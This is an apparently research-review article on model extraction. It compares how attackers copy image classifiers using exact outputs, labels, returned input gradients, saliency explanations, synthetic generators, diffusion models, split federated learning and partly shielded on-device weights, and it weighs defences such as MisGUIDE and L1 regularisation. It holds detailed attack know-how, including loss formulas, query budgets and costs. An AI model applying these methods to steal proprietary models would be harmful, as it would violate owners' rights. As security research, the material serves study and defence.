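Carlini and colleagues went much further and reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers. The experiment again gave the attacker some help. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, questioned the claim that the work required grows only polynomially. A single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, and the chance of finding it inactive can shrink exponentially with depth. They proposed recovering such a unit's weights from its effects on the next layer instead.

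Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) also note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that, in the 2024 paper's experiments, the step that determines the active sides used the trained network's internal values, which a real attacker could not see. A later version of the 2024 paper includes a complete attack that uses only labels, but on an artificial network with specially constructed weights that make this step much easier.

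Ito and colleagues replaced that step with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected, so it requires no further queries. In a test with error-free inputs, the calculation identified the active side for 506 of 510 units, using 50 bends per unit, while the older method identified 337. The researchers then ran complete attacks on trained classifiers of digits and clothing pictures, using labels alone. The table compares these attacks with those that use exact outputs.

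| Attack | Service returns | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Exact logits | One of 128 units | 1.2 million | 99.98% fidelity on test images |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Exact output | One of 128 units | 3 million | Output error below about $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact output | Eight of 8 units (digits) | 300 million | Near-exact on 75% of the input space |
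| Ito and colleagues | Label only | Four of 16 units | 5.3 billion | 98.5% to 100% agreement on random noise |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | Six of 16 units | 106 billion | 99.7% to 99.9% agreement on random noise |

Nearly all the queries in the last two rows were used to collect bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the smaller attack would cost about half a million dollars and the larger one over ten million, although both classifiers could be trained on a laptop. The attacks also left out units that were active on less than 1% of random-noise inputs. Those units might be active more often on actual digits, so the agreement figures may not carry over to real images.

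Attacks using ordinary outputs have exactly recovered trained networks of several layers, but the complete attacks on deep networks involve at most about a hundred hidden units. They also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any numbers as input, and that the service computes with high precision. Researchers are working to relax these conditions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Others have proposed attacks on attention layers, the main component of language models, and on networks with activation functions other than ReLU. Defences have also appeared, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports breaking one of them, a training method by Kurian and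 Aysu.

None of the attacks in the table uses returned gradients, so it is unclear how much gradients would help with deep networks. They would eliminate the error from estimating slopes by finite differences, which matters because accumulated numerical error stopped Liu and colleagues. They would not solve the problems of telling which layer a bend belongs to or finding units that hardly ever switch. Gradients could help most against a service that hides its scores and returns a label with a raw gradient as an explanation. An attacker there would get in one reply the slopes that Ito and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of queries per bend to infer.

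## Training copies of deep image classifiers with gradients

Attacks that work out a network's weights layer by layer have so far fully copied only small networks. To copy a deep image classifier, an attacker has to train a new model on the victim model's outputs, and input gradients can provide more information per query. Milli and colleagues' theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, but they also tested copying with gradients on deeper networks.

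### Gradient matching

In ordinary extraction, the attacker trains the copy to give the same outputs as the victim on the queried inputs. In gradient matching, the attacker also trains it to have the same input gradients. If $f$ is the victim and $\hat f$ the copy, the loss on a query $x$ is

$$\ell(x)=\lambda\,H\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)+\big\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\nabla_x\hat f(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the copy's class probabilities equal the victim's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the outputs count relative to the gradients. (An attacker who receives gradients but no predictions, as in split federated learning, has to do without the output term.)

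Suppose the victim is $f(x)=2x_1-x_2$ and the current copy is $\hat f(x)=x_1$. At the input (1, 1) both give 1, so a loss on outputs alone is zero. Their gradients are (2, −1) and (1, 0), which have a squared distance of 2. This reveals the copy's error, and the difference between the gradients shows whether to raise or lower each weight.

If both models are ReLU networks, a copy that matches the victim's output and gradient at one point also matches it nearby. Deep networks divide the input space into many more linear regions than shallow ones, so one gradient probably reveals less about the rest of the network.

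### Savings on shallow and deep networks

Milli and colleagues trained victim models on 50,000 MNIST digits or 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker had another 10,000 unlabeled images and trained a copy with the victim's architecture. The function queries returned the victim's scores, not just its labels. The table compares the number of queries needed with and without gradients.

| Victim | Data | With gradients | Function queries only | Saving |
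|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1 | 784 | About 1,000-fold |
| Two layers | MNIST | | | About 100-fold |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 10 | 1,000 | About 100-fold |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 | About 100-fold |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | | | About 10-fold |

In the best-known case, a copy of the MNIST convolutional network, which had two convolutional layers and two ordinary ones, reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries. For VGG-11 and ResNet-18, standard deep networks with 11 and 18 layers, the saving in queries is for reaching only 75% accuracy. The size of the saving seems to depend more on the network than on the task. The same convolutional design gave a hundredfold saving on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 took ten times as many queries of either kind.

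Each gradient query returns much more data than a query without gradients. On ResNet-18, the attacker with gradients made a tenth as many queries but received about 30 times as many numbers. On the MNIST convolutional network, the two attackers received similar amounts, roughly 8,000 numbers with gradients and 10,000 without.

Gradient matching is a poor choice for an attacker who has to estimate the gradients. Estimating one gradient by finite differences takes 3,073 queries on CIFAR-10, so the 100 gradients for the convolutional network would take over 300,000. The attacker could train an equally accurate copy on 10,000 ordinary predictions. Switching off a gradient interface should therefore stop this attack, even though the attacker can still estimate gradients.

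### Unknown architectures and random inputs

An attacker may not know the victim's architecture, so the copy may be simpler or more complex than the victim. Milli and colleagues found that gradients helped more when the copy was the more complex of the two. Gradients reduced the number of queries about a hundredfold when a two-layer network copied a one-layer victim, but initially only about tenfold when a one-layer network copied a two-layer victim. This makes sense because a model that is too simple can't reproduce the victim's gradients, however many it receives.

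The results for the deep networks fit that rule less neatly. With gradients, a VGG-11 copy of a ResNet-18 victim still needed about a tenth as many queries as without them, but a ResNet-18 copy of a VGG-11 victim gained very little. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear which architecture is more complex. An attacker who picks the wrong architecture for the copy may therefore save few queries.

Gradients were most useful when the attacker had no suitable images. When the attacker in another test sent random noise instead of digits, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 function queries produced one that was 71% accurate. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the copy was 50% accurate after 10 gradient queries but 11% accurate after 10,000 function queries, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

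A likely reason is that a classifier's scores on noise hardly vary between inputs, while its gradients still depend on its weights. However, a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong half the time is not useful to an attacker. Random inputs make the relative advantage of gradients look larger mainly because an attacker without gradients learns almost nothing from those inputs.

### Gradients on top of better training

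Milli and colleagues trained their copies only on the images they had queried, and measured their tenfold saving at 75% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the semi-supervised copies that Jagielski and colleagues made without gradients passed that level with only 250 answers, while ordinary training needed more than 1,000.

Jagielski and colleagues also tried gradient matching in preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST. It raised fidelity, the copy's rate of agreement with the victim, from 95% to 96.5%, eliminating about a third of the disagreements. This could be useful to an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes, because the last few points of fidelity are the hardest to gain by training. Such measurements of fidelity are rare, and Milli and colleagues measured only accuracy.

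But the improvement is much less dramatic than a hundredfold saving in queries, partly because it is measured by agreement, and a copy that already agrees with the victim on 95% of inputs has little room to improve. Neither paper tested whether gradients reduce the number of queries for an attacker already using semi-supervised training, so the savings from gradients and from unlabelled images may overlap.

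### Extraction with made-up images

An attacker without suitable images can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and use its images as queries. Truong, Walls and colleagues described one version of this attack, DFME, in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020). Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi developed a similar attack, MAZE, at about the same time.

Truong and colleagues first tested how much the choice of real images matters. Their victim, a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10, was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with CIFAR-100, which comes from the same large collection of photographs, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. House-number photographs gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. The images mattered much less on the easier task of copying a house-number classifier, where even random inputs produced a copy with over 84% accuracy.

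In DFME, the attacker alternates between training the copy to disagree less with the victim on generated images and training the generator to produce images on which the two models disagree more. This gives the attacker a continuing supply of new queries on which the copy is still wrong. The images need not be recognisable to a person.

The disagreement is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits:

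$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert v_i(x)-s_i(x)\rvert ,$$

where $v_i$ is the victim's logit for class $i$ and $s_i$ is the copy's. A service normally returns probabilities instead of logits, but the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues found that the logits of their victims averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities recovers them.

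With 20 million queries, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73.2% without the correction to the log-probabilities, and to 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of disagreement between probabilities. Truong and colleagues say the KL divergence did worse because its gradient becomes very small as the copy approaches the victim, which leaves little signal for training the generator.

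### The step that a returned gradient replaces

To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each of the generator's weights $\theta$. The weights affect the disagreement only through the image $x$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L,\qquad
\nabla_x L=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(v_i-s_i)\,\big(\nabla_x v_i-\nabla_x s_i\big).$$

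The attacker owns the generator and the copy, so they can compute $\partial x/\partial\theta$ and $\nabla_x s_i$ locally. The victim's output for the image gives the signs. The attacker lacks only $\nabla_x v_i$, the victim's input gradient.

DFME and MAZE estimate the missing part from function queries. The attacker moves the image a small distance $\epsilon$ in $m$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and measures how much the disagreement changes:

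$$\nabla_x L\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_j)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_j ,$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. Suppose the true gradient is (2, −3) and the attacker tries the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The slope in that direction is $2\times0.6-3\times0.8=-1.2$, so the estimate is $2\times(-1.2)\times(0.6,0.8)$, or (−1.44, −1.92). The first number even has the wrong sign. But the estimate is still on the correct side overall, because a small step along it increases the disagreement.

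*MEGEX* (2021), by Miura and colleagues, describes an attack on a service that returns gradients as explanations. The attacker uses the returned gradient in the chain rule instead of estimating it. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the paper proves that the resulting generator update is the same as one computed with full access to the victim's weights.

The formula needs a gradient for each of the ten classes. A service that explained only its predicted class would supply just one, and requesting the other nine separately could take more queries than the estimate does.

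### Six queries instead of seven

Returned gradients save few queries. In each round of DFME, the attacker updates the copy five times and the generator once. For each image in a batch, the copy's updates take five queries and the generator's update takes $m+1$, one for the image itself and one for each of $m$ directions. DFME uses one direction, so a round takes seven queries per image. MAZE uses ten directions and takes 16. MEGEX, which uses returned gradients, needs one query for the generator's update and takes six in total. It therefore needs 6/7 as many queries per round as DFME and 3/8 as many as MAZE.

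On CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, MEGEX's copy reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for a DFME copy trained for comparison. MEGEX uses six queries per round instead of DFME's seven, so it completes a sixth more rounds within the same budget. The extra rounds can't account for the 11.7-point gap, because when Truong and colleagues raised DFME's budget from 20 million to 30 million queries, its accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 89.9%. Most of MEGEX's gain must come from using exact gradients.

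DFME's gradient estimates are crude. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.014 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The attack works because each estimate points slightly toward the true gradient and the errors tend to cancel over many updates. When Truong and colleagues randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy.

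Another of their results makes it less obvious that exact gradients should help so much. They tested how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy when it used different numbers of directions to estimate the gradient. It needed about 10 million with one direction or three, and 20 million with ten. At 256 images per batch, those totals allow roughly 5,600, 4,300 and 4,900 rounds, so the better estimates barely reduced the amount of training. However, even with ten directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.06. An exact gradient is a much bigger improvement than any they tested, and computing one by finite differences would take 3,073 queries per image.

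### How much of the gain survives

The 80.6% baseline is low. Truong and colleagues originally reported 88.1% for DFME with the same number of queries. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) got 88.4% in *MisGUIDE* when they reran DFME from published code to test a defence. Compared with the original 88.1%, the advantage of returned gradients falls from 11.7 points to 4.2.

A later version of the MEGEX paper has slightly different results, which Oksuz and colleagues cite in their review. The table collects the CIFAR-10 figures.

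| Attack | Reported in | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 88.1% |
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | 30 million | 89.9% |
| DFME | *MEGEX*, 2021 version | 20 million | 80.6% |
| MEGEX | *MEGEX*, 2021 version | 20 million | 92.3% |
| DFME | *MEGEX*, later version | 20 million | 81.13% |
| MEGEX | *MEGEX*, later version | 2.5 million | 81.13% |
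| MEGEX | *MEGEX*, later version | 20 million | 91.61% |

In the later version, MEGEX matches its DFME baseline with an eighth as many queries. This ratio also depends on the baseline. In the original experiments, DFME reached 85% after about 10 million queries, so it must have passed 81.13% before then. Compared with that version of DFME, MEGEX reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of four. Its advantage at 20 million queries is 3.5 points.

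Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because the victim models and training settings may differ. The comparison within the MEGEX paper is better controlled, but it probably overstates the benefit to an attacker who can make DFME work as well as the DFME paper reports. Exact gradients may partly compensate for a training setup in which DFME's gradient estimates worked badly.

These attacks are evidently hard to reproduce. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10, they got only 45.6% accuracy, well below what its inventors had reported, and the inventors declined to share their code. Changing the training loss shifted DFME's accuracy by 11.4 points, almost as much as the gain that MEGEX attributes to gradients.

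The gain also depended on the loss and the task. *MEGEX* reports no benefit from returned gradients with the KL divergence. If that loss provides very little signal near the end of training, computing its gradient exactly would not help much. *MEGEX* also reports no benefit on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where estimated gradients already work well. DFME's copy was 95.2% accurate there after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the victim.

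At a hundredth of a cent per query, 20 million queries cost $2,000 and 2.5 million cost $250. Real attacks would cost more, because the attacker would also pay for queries used in failed runs and in tuning. The MEGEX experiments restarted runs that failed, and Truong and colleagues left the queries they used to tune their settings out of the budget.

### Smoothed and integrated gradients

Services that show saliency maps often process the gradient to make it easier to read. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy versions of the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line from a reference image, such as a black square, to the input, then multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel differs between the two images. Both methods blur local detail, which might make the gradients less useful to an attacker.

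Milli and colleagues found that matching SmoothGrad gradients instead of raw ones made practically no difference to the accuracy of the copy. They averaged the gradients from ten noisy versions of each image. For MNIST, they chose the amount of noise that produced the clearest saliency maps, which was 1,000 times the standard deviation of the data. No amount produced a sharp map for VGG-11 or ResNet-18, so they used noise equal to the standard deviation. They expect that more smoothing would eventually degrade the copy.

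Oksuz and colleagues report that MEGEX, a data-free extraction attack, worked with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but was less effective with them on CIFAR-10. DFME works even with estimates that are almost perpendicular to the true gradient, possibly because its errors are random and tend to cancel over many updates. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients instead distort the gradient in a consistent way, which could keep pushing the generator in a wrong direction.

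In a later paper with the same main title, *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) introduced an attack aimed at Integrated Gradients. They also examined images from partly trained generators to see how processing the explanations affected the generators' output.

Processing is an unreliable defence for the owner. It did not help against an attacker who had natural images, and it helped against one without them only on the harder task. It also increases the computation needed to run the explanation service, since averaging over ten noisy images takes ten gradient computations per request.

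### Copies trained on saliency maps

An attacker can use other kinds of explanation in the same way as gradients, by adding a loss for the difference between the victim's explanation of an image and the copy's. Grad-CAM, for example, makes a coarse heat map from the activity in a network's later layers. LIME hides parts of an image, measures how the scores change, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both methods give some information about which parts of an image affected the output, although neither returns the victim's input gradient.

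Yan and colleagues tested this idea in three studies, which Oksuz and colleagues compare in their review. In DTMEA, the attacker trains the copy to predict the victim's outputs and explanations together. Compared with training on outputs alone, this raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. These are the best results across four explanation methods, so typical gains would be smaller.

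Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner comparisons in the field because the attacks with and without explanations share a design. They argue that the right baseline for any such attack is the same attacker with the same data and query budget but no explanations. Many papers also change the training method or the choice of queries, then credit the explanations with the whole improvement.

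The second attack, DMEAE, adds an explanation loss to data-free extraction. Yan and colleagues tested it on SVHN and CIFAR-10 in their 2023 paper, *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*. Copies trained with Grad-CAM or LIME maps were more accurate than copies made by two other data-free attacks, DFME and DaST. This is weaker evidence for the value of explanations than DTMEA's comparison, because different attacks can differ in many other ways. The MEGEX experiments show that such comparisons also depend heavily on how well the baseline was tuned.

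XaMEA, the third attack, combines explanations and predictions. It also works against services that return no explanations, because attackers can derive the explanation maps on their own. Copies trained on these maps kept part of the advantage provided by the service's maps.

A map that the attacker derives from the victim's predictions can't contain more information about the victim than those predictions do. If it still improves the copy, either the attacker used extra queries to make it or the explanation loss helps the copy learn more from the same answers. In both cases, that part of the improvement did not come from the service's explanations, so an owner who switched them off would remove only the rest of the improvement.

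Using explanations to choose queries has worked less well on images than on tabular data. Oksuz and colleagues' earlier attack, AUTOLYCUS, uses LIME and another method, SHAP, to find the input values that matter most, then changes those values to explore the victim's decision boundaries. It copied several simple models of tabular data with few queries, including a logistic regression model for breast cancer that took 100 queries. On images, explanations of individual pixels contained too little information to guide the search, because a single pixel, unlike many table columns, rarely matters on its own.

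### Perturbing the explanations

A service could also deliberately add errors to its explanations. In the DMEAE experiments, Yan and colleagues altered the maps with a method normally used to make adversarial examples. The copy's accuracy changed by only 0.49 points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a visible change can still leave most of the useful structure intact.

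The attacker in that experiment still received correct predictions, so removing the explanations altogether would only have reduced the attack to an ordinary data-free one. The effect of perturbing the explanations therefore can't be larger than their contribution to the attack. The same attack's accuracy without explanations would be needed to tell whether 0.65 points is a large or small part of that contribution.

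If the service draws new random noise for each reply, the attacker can also remove much of it by requesting the same explanation repeatedly and averaging the results. Averaging 100 replies reduces the noise tenfold. Always returning the same noise for the same image prevents this, but the attacker can then average over slightly different images, as SmoothGrad does. This takes extra queries, so noise may still be worthwhile when the attacker can make only a limited number.

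Perturbing predictions has worked much better, at least against DFME. Gurve and colleagues' defence, MisGUIDE, checks whether a query resembles the victim's training data. If it doesn't, the service returns random scores with a probability the owner sets. At the setting they recommend, the accuracy of a DFME copy fell from 88.4% to 22.5%, while the victim's own accuracy on test images fell from 95.5% to 91.8%. An older defence, Adaptive Misinformation, cut the copy's accuracy further, to 14.0%, but also cut the victim's to 77.2%.

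MisGUIDE detects unusual queries using a large pretrained network that the model's owner has fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. This network was 98.1% accurate on that dataset, making it a better classifier than the model it protects. An owner with such a network might prefer to sell access to it instead, and would then need another way to protect it.

Gurve and colleagues did not test a service that returns explanations. If such a service randomised its scores but still returned correct gradients, an attacker could train on the gradients. MisGUIDE would therefore have to falsify the scores and gradients consistently, because the attacker could use a mismatch to identify which answers to discard.

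### Generators that don't need the victim's gradient

Returned gradients help MEGEX because DFME's generator needs the victim's input gradient. Later attacks, such as DisGUIDE (Rosenthal et al., 2023), do not need that gradient. In DisGUIDE, the attacker trains more than one copy and trains the generator to produce images on which the copies disagree. Because the attacker owns the copies, it can compute their gradients exactly and update the generator without querying the victim.

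When Gurve and colleagues used DisGUIDE to copy an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy was 94.2% accurate, against 95.5% for the victim. That is higher than MEGEX's 92.3%, although DisGUIDE used no gradients from the service. With hard labels alone, DisGUIDE's copy reached 87.5%, nearly as high as DFME's with full probabilities. They don't state how many queries these runs used, but they describe DisGUIDE as needing fewer than DFME and MAZE.

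A gradient interface may therefore add much less to the best data-free attacks than it added to DFME. The MEGEX results measure how much the interface's gradients help steer the generator, and DisGUIDE steers its generator without them. An attacker using DisGUIDE might still benefit from matching gradients when training the copies, but the MEGEX results don't show this.

Other attacks reduce the number of queries by making better use of each image. DFHL-RS (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is designed for services that return only hard labels. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attack generates images near the victim's decision boundaries and reuses them in later training. Reuse requires no new queries, because the attacker already has the victim's labels for those images.

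The newest attacks replace the untrained generator with a diffusion model, which has already learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. An untrained generator wastes many queries at the start, when its images are close to noise and the copy can't yet provide useful guidance. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker writes prompts for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, sends the resulting pictures to the victim in a single pass, and trains the copy on the victim's hard labels. The attacker never adjusts the generator in response to the victim, so access to the victim's gradients would not improve the pictures.

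*DiMEx* (2026) uses the same feedback but searches for useful queries among the lists of numbers that a diffusion model can turn into pictures. These lists are much shorter than the pictures' lists of pixel values. DiMEx searches them with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, so it needs no gradients from the victim.

These attacks are "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker doesn't have to collect any images. The diffusion model was trained on a huge collection of pictures, and prompting it for a frog or a lorry produces images close to those in the victim's task, so the attacker is in a similar position to one with a good candidate pool. Realistic pictures are also likely to be harder for a defence like MisGUIDE to detect than the output of DFME's generator, because they look more like the images that honest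 customers send.

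## Knowing part of the weights

An attacker who copies a model from its answers alone has to learn every layer. Some attackers have less to learn because they already have part of the model. This can happen when a training scheme divides the layers between a server and its clients, when a phone protects only some of the layers stored on it, or when hardware leaks some of the bits that encode the weights.

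### Split federated learning

In ordinary federated learning, clients train a shared model on their own data, and the server regularly sends each client the averaged model, so any client can keep a full copy. Split federated learning prevents this by giving clients only the first layers. To adjust those layers, a client needs only the gradient that the server returns, so the server can withhold its predictions.

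Li and colleagues' results support withholding predictions. When they let the attacker see predictions, the data-free attack DFME accurately copied a model with five server layers using 2 million queries, a tenth of the number its inventors had used on a complete network.

Gradients can still give a lot away. Suppose the server holds only the final layer. Let $w_k$ be the weights leading to class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability of that class. For an input sent with label $y$, the server returns

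$$g_y=\sum_k p_k w_k-w_y .$$

A client can send the same input twice, first with label 1 and then with label 2. If the server's weights haven't changed, the probability-weighted sum of the class weights is the same in both gradients, and subtracting gives $g_1-g_2=w_2-w_1$. With ten classes, the client can compute the difference between any two classes' weights from ten gradients. The class probabilities depend only on those differences and the layer's constants, so withholding a single layer barely protects it.

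### Gradients, known layers and data compared

When the server has several layers, the attacker has no such shortcut and must train replacements for them. Li and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, and in all of them the attacker keeps the known layers.

- Crafted inputs: the attacker starts with random noise and a label, and uses the returned gradients to adjust the noise until the loss for that label is low. The copy then trains on many such pairs.
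- Generator: the attacker trains a generator network to produce low-loss inputs of the same kind.
- Gradient matching: the attacker sends images from a similar dataset, trying each with different labels, and trains the copy to give the same gradients.
- Training images: the attacker has 1,000 of the victim's training images with their labels, and requests no gradients.
- Soft labels: the attacker has the same 1,000 images and also compares the gradients for different labels. If the gradient for "dog" points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the true label, "cat", the copy learns to give "dog" some probability too.

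The victim was VGG-11, an 11-layer network that was 91.89% accurate on CIFAR-10. Clients were only fine-tuning it, so the server's weights hardly changed. The gradient attacks could use up to 100,000 gradients. The table gives the copy's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Data | Gradients | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | None | Yes | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 |
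| Generator | None | Yes | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-100 images | Yes | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 |
| Training images | 1,000 training images | No | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 |
| Soft labels | 1,000 training images | Yes | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 |
| No known layers | 1,000 training images | No | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 |

With two server layers, every attack that used the known layers matched the victim. Gradient matching produced the most faithful copy, which agreed with the victim on 99.87% of test images. With eight server layers, attacks that had no training images fell to between 12% and 35%, where guessing would get 10%.

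The last three rows show what each kind of information adds. With eight server layers, an attacker with only the 1,000 images reached 49.64%. Adding the three known layers raised this by 20.6 points, and adding gradients raised it by one more. With five server layers, the six known layers added 41.2 points, and gradients lowered the result by 0.3 points. An attacker who already has the known layers and some training images therefore gained almost nothing from gradients on this task.

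Gradients matter much more to an attacker without training images, who has no other information about the server's layers. When the server held five layers, gradients were enough to make a copy with over 80% accuracy. In these experiments, gradients mostly served as a substitute for training data and helped little when the attacker already had it.

The value of the known layers is less clear than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues compared them only with untrained layers. The early layers of a public model might have helped nearly as much, since the first layers of an image classifier pick out edges, textures and other features that are useful for many tasks.

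Their other experiments include exceptions. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, soft labels raised accuracy from 67.70% to 74.46% when the server held five layers, almost matching the victim's 74.62%. Gradient matching also worked much better on MobileNetV2, a more compact network. It reached 91.86% accuracy without any training images when the server held the last five blocks, compared with the victim's 93.82%. The number of withheld layers therefore does not reliably predict how well gradients will work on a different network.

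Gradient matching is also fragile. When the attacker could request only 10,000 gradients from a VGG-11 model with five server layers, the copy was 65.77% accurate if its new layers had the same design as the server's. Accuracy was between 11% and 18% if the new layers were twice or half as wide, or if there was one more or one fewer. These differences in design affected the other attacks much less. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of gradient matching fell from 57.87% with four server layers to 1.28% with five, which is about the level of guessing.

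Training images also help less when they cover less of the task. With five server layers, a copy trained on images from only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was still 88.90% accurate, but accuracy was 79.30% with images from two classes.

### Gradients from a model still in training

Gradients are much less useful when clients are training a model from scratch. The server's weights keep changing, so a gradient from an earlier step describes an outdated model. An input crafted to have a low loss at one point in training may have a high loss under the final model.

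Gradient matching lost the most accuracy. With two server layers, its accuracy fell from 92.02% on the fine-tuned model to 53.06%. The crafted inputs and the generator each reached 85.99% with two server layers, but only 36% and 40%, respectively, with five.

In this setting, gradients could even make a copy worse. An attacker with 5,000 training images and the known layers reached 78.64% with eight server layers. Adding soft labels from gradients reduced this to 56.78%.

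The attack also lowered the victim model's accuracy by two to three points, because the attacker's noise and deliberately wrong labels entered the shared training. Li and colleagues got better results by starting the attack after 160 of the 200 passes through the data, when the training steps were smaller and the gradients more consistent.

### Protecting the model or the clients' data

A server could protect its model by keeping more of the layers, but this puts the clients' data at greater risk. The values that a client sends after one or two layers still closely resemble the original image, and a server can train a network to turn them back into images. When Li and colleagues raised the server's share from four layers to five, the error in the reconstructed images fell from 0.0217 to 0.0114. They therefore consider a model with very few client layers impractical, but the eight-layer split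 is the only one in the table that clearly resisted copying.

Attackers can also reconstruct text. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), the client runs the first six of GPT-2's twelve layers. An attacker who saw what the client sent, but no gradients, reconstructed 13.71% of 32-token documents exactly. A dishonest server can also return false gradients that train the client's layers to produce values that are easier to turn back into the original data, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026).

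The server can also copy the clients' layers. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes one such attack, UnSplit, in which the server trains a stand-in for the client's layers to produce the same intermediate values. There appears to be no newer study of the opposite attack, in which a client uses gradients to copy the server's layers.

As a defence, Li and colleagues tried L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. They applied it to the clients' layers to make them extract fewer features useful to an attacker. The table shows its effect with five server layers, against an attacker with 1,000 training images.

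| Strength of the penalty | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71% | 90.23% | 94.73% |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 91.10% |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 86.01% |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 80.78% |

At every penalty strength, the copy lost roughly twice as much accuracy as the victim. The weakest penalty lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.3 points and the copy's by 2.8, and it also made the clients' images harder to reconstruct. This is a small gain, since the copy was still 87% accurate. The defence was worse with four server layers, because the strongest penalty reduced the victim's accuracy almost as much as the copy's, by 8.5 points compared with 10.5.

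### Models partly shielded on a device

Many apps run a model on the user's phone, where the user could read the weights from memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of hardware that the rest of the device can't read. Running a whole network inside one can make it about 50 times slower, so designers often protect part of the network and run the rest on the ordinary graphics processor. They assume that an attacker can learn little more from the exposed part than from the model's answers.

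*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on five published designs. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture as the victim, replaces its weights with the exposed ones wherever possible, and fine-tunes the result on the victim's hard labels. The attacker is allowed fewer than one query per 100 training images. For comparison, another attacker starts from the same public model and makes the same queries, but sees none of the victim's weights.

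The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the copy's accuracy relative to that of a copy made by an attacker who sees no weights, averaged over three architectures and four datasets.

| What the hardware protects | Copy's accuracy | Membership inference accuracy | Average relative accuracy of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 70.37% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | 87.55% | 65.01% | 3.92 |
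| First four layers | 93.94% | 66.59% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 59.12% | 3.91 |
| A random fifth of the layers | 92.61% | 52.67% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 91.58% | 69.53% | 4.28 |
| Everything | 19.88% | 50.00% | 1.00 |

None of the five designs came close to full protection. Hiding the last layer fails because the attacker already has all the features that feed into it, and the layer itself is small. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, it has 5,130 of about 11 million parameters. Hiding the first layers fails because fine-tuning usually changes a public model's weights only slightly, so the public model's own first layers are a good substitute.

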